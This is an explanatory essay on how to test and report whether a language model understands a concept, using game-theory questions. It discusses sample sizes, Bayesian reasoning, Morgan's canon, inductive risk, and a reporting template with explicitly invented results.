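- Every answer gets a *score* from 0 to 1.
- The *passing grade* is the lowest acceptable average score, such as 0.7.
- An answer that scores 0 is *ridiculous*. The chance of one must stay below a very low limit, such as 0.001.
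- "I don't know" is an allowed answer. It scores very low for 1 + 1 but high for a famous unsolved problem.

An examiner might give M 0.3 for overlooking a tie, and 0 for recommending an option that gives Ann a lower payoff than another option in every column. If the question asks about Ben's strategies but leaves out his payoffs, "I don't know" should score 1. A model fails if it gives a ridiculous answer to one question in fifty, even if it averages 0.9. The limit on ridiculous answers is above zero because people who understand a subject also have occasional lapses, and no finite test could show that a model never has them.

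Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding as answering well across the whole scope, which puts them closer to Dr Benchmark than to Dr Decode. A score on a sample of that scope is still only evidence of understanding.

They concluded in 2024 that language models could not be said to understand any but trivial domains. In one example, from November 2023, ChatGPT had to work out the order of three events. It wrote that event A started first, then put A last. They based their conclusion on examples like this and did not run their own procedure on a model. The models they discussed are now obsolete, so their conclusion is of historical interest, but anyone can apply the procedure to a current model.

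### How many questions

Suppose the examiner draws n questions at random from the scope and marks each answer right or wrong. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that M's score on the sample is far from its true accuracy:

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For the measured accuracy to be within 5 points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence, ε and the right-hand side are both 0.05. This gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738.

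If M gave ridiculous answers 1% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So if the examiner sees none in 300 answers, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

| Independent questions | Margin of error for accuracy | Highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers, if there were none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 7.8 points | 1.0% |
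| 738 | 5.0 points | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

The margins in the middle column are cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a bound that is tighter for very high and very low scores. With their bound, an average of 0.9 on 100 questions is enough for a passing grade of up to 0.81, and on 1,000 questions it is enough for a passing grade of 0.875. All these figures depend on the questions being independent, so ten wordings of one question don't count as ten questions.

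A 1% rate of ridiculous answers may still be far too high. If a thousand people consult M every day, ten of them could get one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit by deciding how long M should go without a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of none in 100 questions, the rate must be about one in 2,000. Confirming that rate would take about 5,800 questions without a ridiculous answer.

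A recommended rule of thumb is to ask 1,000 questions to estimate the model's average score and 10,000 to check how often it gives ridiculous answers. If an expert charges $10 to mark each answer, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the examiner has to pay again for each new version of the model. Questions about payoff tables cost almost nothing because a program can write them and mark the answers.

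### Whether an explanation can replace questions

Teachers ask students to explain their answers instead of setting exams with 10,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham think this works because an explanation describes a procedure that would also answer many unasked questions. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature, and the system explains a correct method of multiplying. The examiner can then give it credit for all the multiplication and ask only about literature. By Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculation, each literature question is worth about four ordinary questions for estimating the average score, and about two for putting a limit on how often the system gives ridiculous answers.

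This calculation assumes first that the system used the procedure it described, and second that it would use that procedure reliably on every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the second assumption the more optimistic one. Both are doubtful for language models, which can misdescribe their own methods and, as the potemkin study found, can define a concept correctly but misapply it. So if M explains that one should compare Ann's payoffs column by column, the examiner can't give it credit for all the tables on the strength of that explanation alone.

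Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures, such as computer code, so convincing words are not enough. If M writes a program that compares payoffs, and someone runs it on every table, both assumptions hold, but the credit belongs to M and its program together.

An explanation can still save some work by suggesting that M handles all tables in the same way, which the examiner can check with a small random sample. If M's true accuracy on tables were 95%, it would get 60 out of 60 right less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. A perfect score on 60 tables is therefore good evidence of an accuracy above 95%. That score would be equally good evidence without the explanation, so the evidence comes mostly from the 60 answers.

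### What a sample leaves out

A random sample supports conclusions only about the scope it was drawn from. Ten thousand correct answers about two-player tables don't guarantee correct answers about stories, three-player games or tables in Korean. M may well do equally well on those, but that is a guess about which of its abilities occur together, and a larger sample of two-player tables won't make the guess any safer.

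The mix of questions matters too. If 90% of the scope is tables and 10% is stories, a model that gets 99% of the tables and 30% of the stories right will average 92% and pass easily. The examiner should therefore sample tables and stories separately, with enough of each to support a conclusion about it.

People who write questions also tend to leave out whatever seems too obvious to ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham aren't sure how serious this is, since a system without the obvious knowledge should eventually fail harder questions too. This is reasonable to expect of people, but a model can succeed and fail in combinations that people don't. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also allow the examiner to widen the scope when an unexpected failure reveals a kind of question that nobody had considered.

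### How a test changes an observer's mind

Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, propose that a system understands language under given conditions if and only if an average observer who has seen its test results puts the probability that it understands above some threshold. The people with a stake in the result choose the conditions and the threshold, or appoint experts to do so. The proposal starts from an interpretation of Turing that treats intelligence like colour. Something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, and similarly a machine is intelligent if it seems intelligent to an average interrogator in Turing's test.

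Sugawara and Tsugita say that their proposal concerns how we know that a system understands, and that it takes no position on what understanding is. Read that way, it usefully separates how probable a claim is from how probable it must be before we accept it. It would be hard to accept as an account of what understanding is, because ELIZA would then understand if enough observers were fooled by it.

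*Bayes's theorem* shows how test results should change the probability. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that M understands strict dominance, in the sense of the broad claim, and that it has only memorised questions from textbooks. M then passes an exam taken from a textbook. A model that understood the concept would pass with probability 0.95. A model that had memorised questions would pass with probability 0.60, because it might not have seen all of these. After the exam, the probability that M understands is

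(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

The pass barely helps, because memory explains it nearly as well. The examiner now alters the payoffs so that remembered answers are wrong. A model that understood would pass this exam with probability 0.90, and one that had memorised questions with probability 0.10. If M passes, the probability that it understands rises to

(0.61 × 0.90) / (0.61 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.10) ≈ 0.93

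If M fails, the probability drops to 15%. An observer who started with a 10% probability that M understands the concept would reach 61% after both passes, so two people who agree on every result can still disagree about how likely M is to understand it.

The 93% depends on the two exams being independent given each hypothesis. This means that once we know whether M understands or has memorised, its result on one exam doesn't affect its chance of passing the other. If M passed ten textbook exams and the observer treated them as independent, the probability would reach 99%. But if any model that passes one of them would pass them all, the other nine add no evidence and the probability should stay at 61%.

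The calculation also assumes that understanding and memory are the only possibilities. If every table in both exams had a strictly dominant strategy, a model that just looked for the largest payoff would pass as easily as one that understood. An observer who began by giving understanding, memory and this shortcut a probability of one third each would, after two passes, give understanding only 48%, the same as the shortcut.

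All these probabilities are invented. An examiner could estimate some of them, for instance by training a small model on the textbook questions and seeing how often it passes each exam. The starting probabilities are harder to justify, which is a good reason to publish the results in a form that lets readers use their own.

### Morgan's canon

Some people would give the simpler explanation an advantage from the start. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. A dog that opens a latched gate with its nose, for example, may have learned to do so by trial and error, without understanding how the latch works. Morgan's rule, known as *Morgan's canon*, seems to favour explaining M's behaviour by memory rather than understanding.

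In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the rule and rejects all of them as guides to research. The strictest bans mental explanations of animal behaviour altogether, and the mildest is just a reminder to students of cases like Clever Hans. The two in between differ on what we should conclude about M after the textbook exam. The *conservative* version would require us to conclude that M has memorised the questions, although the observer above considers this less likely than understanding. The *restraining* version would only require us to withhold judgement until we have ruled out memory.

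Fitzpatrick objects that wrongly denying an ability is as much a mistake as wrongly attributing one. In the twentieth century, many psychologists explained all animal behaviour by simple conditioning, without enough evidence. Karl von Frisch spent decades showing that honeybees tell one another where food is, and might have given up if he had accepted the simpler explanation that they follow a scent. The restraining version is also too demanding if it requires us to rule out every lower explanation, because scientists can rarely do that.

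It isn't always clear which explanation is simpler, either. A short rule for comparing payoffs seems simpler than a memory of a hundred million tables, but the canon might count memory as the lower faculty. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) argues that Morgan had a better argument for it than most philosophers have recognised. His argument assumes that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Natural selection didn't produce M, so this argument gives no direct reason to apply the canon to M.

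Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with *evidentialism*, the view that we shouldn't endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives. Evidence about a particular species can still make the lower explanation more likely. Similarly, since language models often memorise published text, an observer may reasonably start by thinking it very likely that M has memorised a famous problem. But the observer shouldn't assume the same about a new table with random payoffs. Evidentialism seems right, but it doesn't specify how strongly the evidence must favour an explanation before we accept it.

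### The cost of being wrong

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that how strong the evidence must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner held that this decision is partly ethical. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

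For M, the two possible mistakes are *false attribution*, treating it as understanding strict dominance when it doesn't, and *false denial*, treating it as not understanding when it does. Let A be the cost of false attribution, D the cost of false denial and p the probability that M understands. Acting on the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pD. Acting on it is therefore better when

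p > A / (A + D)

With invented costs, the same evidence is enough for some uses of M and too weak for others:

| Use of M | A | D | Threshold | After the textbook exam (61%) | After both exams (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting quizzes that a teacher checks | 1 | 1 | 50% | Enough | Enough |
| Tutoring students alone | 4 | 1 | 80% | Not enough | Enough |
| Advising a company on a large auction | 19 | 1 | 95% | Not enough | Not enough |

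False denial is sometimes the worse mistake. Suppose the concept is a way of breaking into computer networks, and the company will release the model without safeguards if it decides the model doesn't understand the concept. If false denial is 19 times as bad as false attribution (A = 1, D = 19), the threshold falls to 5%. Even a model that failed the altered exam, and so has only a 15% chance of understanding, should get the safeguards. A rule that always puts the burden of proof on the person who attributes understanding would be dangerous here.

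The consequences of a wrong verdict don't change the probability that M understands strict dominance, which is the same whether or not a teacher checks its quizzes. So the examiner should arguably report the 93% and leave any decision to the people a wrong verdict would affect. Rudner considered this objection and replied that reporting a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 93%. His reply isn't entirely convincing, because the examiner could report a range, or just the marks, and leave the rest to the reader.

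Douglas's stronger reply, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that researchers also take risks when they choose methods and interpret data, and that the public never sees most of those choices. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm, and only a better experiment can reduce both. M's examiner makes similar choices. When two markers disagree about an answer, for instance, the examiner risks false attribution by counting it as right or false denial by counting it as wrong. Someone using a published score can't correct for this without knowing which rule the examiner chose.

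The word "understands" is itself risky. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, worry about psychological terms with a long and disputed history, such as "theory of mind" and "agency", and mention "understanding" as one that AI researchers use too freely. They warn that researchers in different fields may misunderstand one another, that the public and lawmakers may draw conclusions about a machine's moral or legal status, and that familiar words may obscure abilities that are unlike ours and deserve new names.

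Shevlin and Halina recommend that AI researchers learn from the standards of evidence used in the study of animal minds. For example, a program called ToMnet passed a traditional test of theory of mind after training on the behaviour of simple simulated agents. Psychologists would say that it was predicting behaviour without attributing thoughts to anyone. Shevlin and Halina find this impressive because it showed that a system could pass the test that way. An examiner can follow their advice by reporting what the model did before deciding whether to call it understanding.

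### Reporting the claim

A good report lets readers with other starting probabilities, or other costs, reach their own verdict. Sugawara and Tsugita adapt a list of six steps from educational testing, each of which needs support:

1. The questions cover the ability that the test is meant to measure.
2. The scores reflect the quality of the answers.
3. Someone who repeated the test would get similar results.
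4. The ability explains the scores better than shortcuts do.
5. The system also does well on related tasks.
6. The results are suitable for their intended use.

The template below covers these steps, except that it lists further related tasks as untested. The details and results for M are invented. A ridiculous answer here names an option that pays less than another option in every column. The margins of error come from Hoeffding's inequality.

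| Item | Report for M |
|---|---|
| System | M, version of 1 September, with reasoning switched on and no tools or tutor |
| Target | Strict dominance in games with two players and two to four options each |
| Sense of "understands" | An ability to apply the concept, with no requirement of experience or a particular history |
| Questions | 800 tables with labelled payoffs and 800 games described in sentences, all new, with random payoffs. Half of each set had no strictly dominant strategy. |
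| Procedure | The examiner fixed the prompt after practice on other questions, and asked each test question once in a fresh conversation. |
| Standard, chosen in advance | At least 90% right and fewer than 1% ridiculous answers, for use as a study aid |
| Marking | A program compared the payoffs. Two game theorists separately checked 100 answers and disagreed with the program on one. |
| Result for tables | 776 right, or 97%, give or take 5 points. No ridiculous answers, so the rate is probably below 0.4%. |
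| Result for sentences | 480 right, or 60%, give or take 5 points. Twelve ridiculous answers, or 1.5%. |
| People's results | 50 students who knew the definition got 95% right on tables and 93% on sentences. |
| Explanations ruled out for tables | Memory of published questions, and choosing the largest payoff, the highest total or the best worst case |
| Not tested | Larger games, three or more players, other languages and M's internal workings |
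| What would change the verdict | Finding the test questions in M's training data, failures on labelled tables in a new layout, or a prompt that fixes the errors with sentences without explaining dominance |
| Narrow claim | Supported for labelled tables |
| Broad claim | Not supported, because M often fails on ordinary descriptions that students handle easily |
| Explanatory claim | Comparing columns is the best explanation anyone has proposed for M's success with tables, but nobody has checked it inside M. |

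Few people will read the whole table, so the report also needs a one-sentence summary that others can quote without misleading anyone. For M, it could be "M reliably finds strictly dominant strategies in small labelled tables, but is often wrong when the same kind of game is described in sentences."
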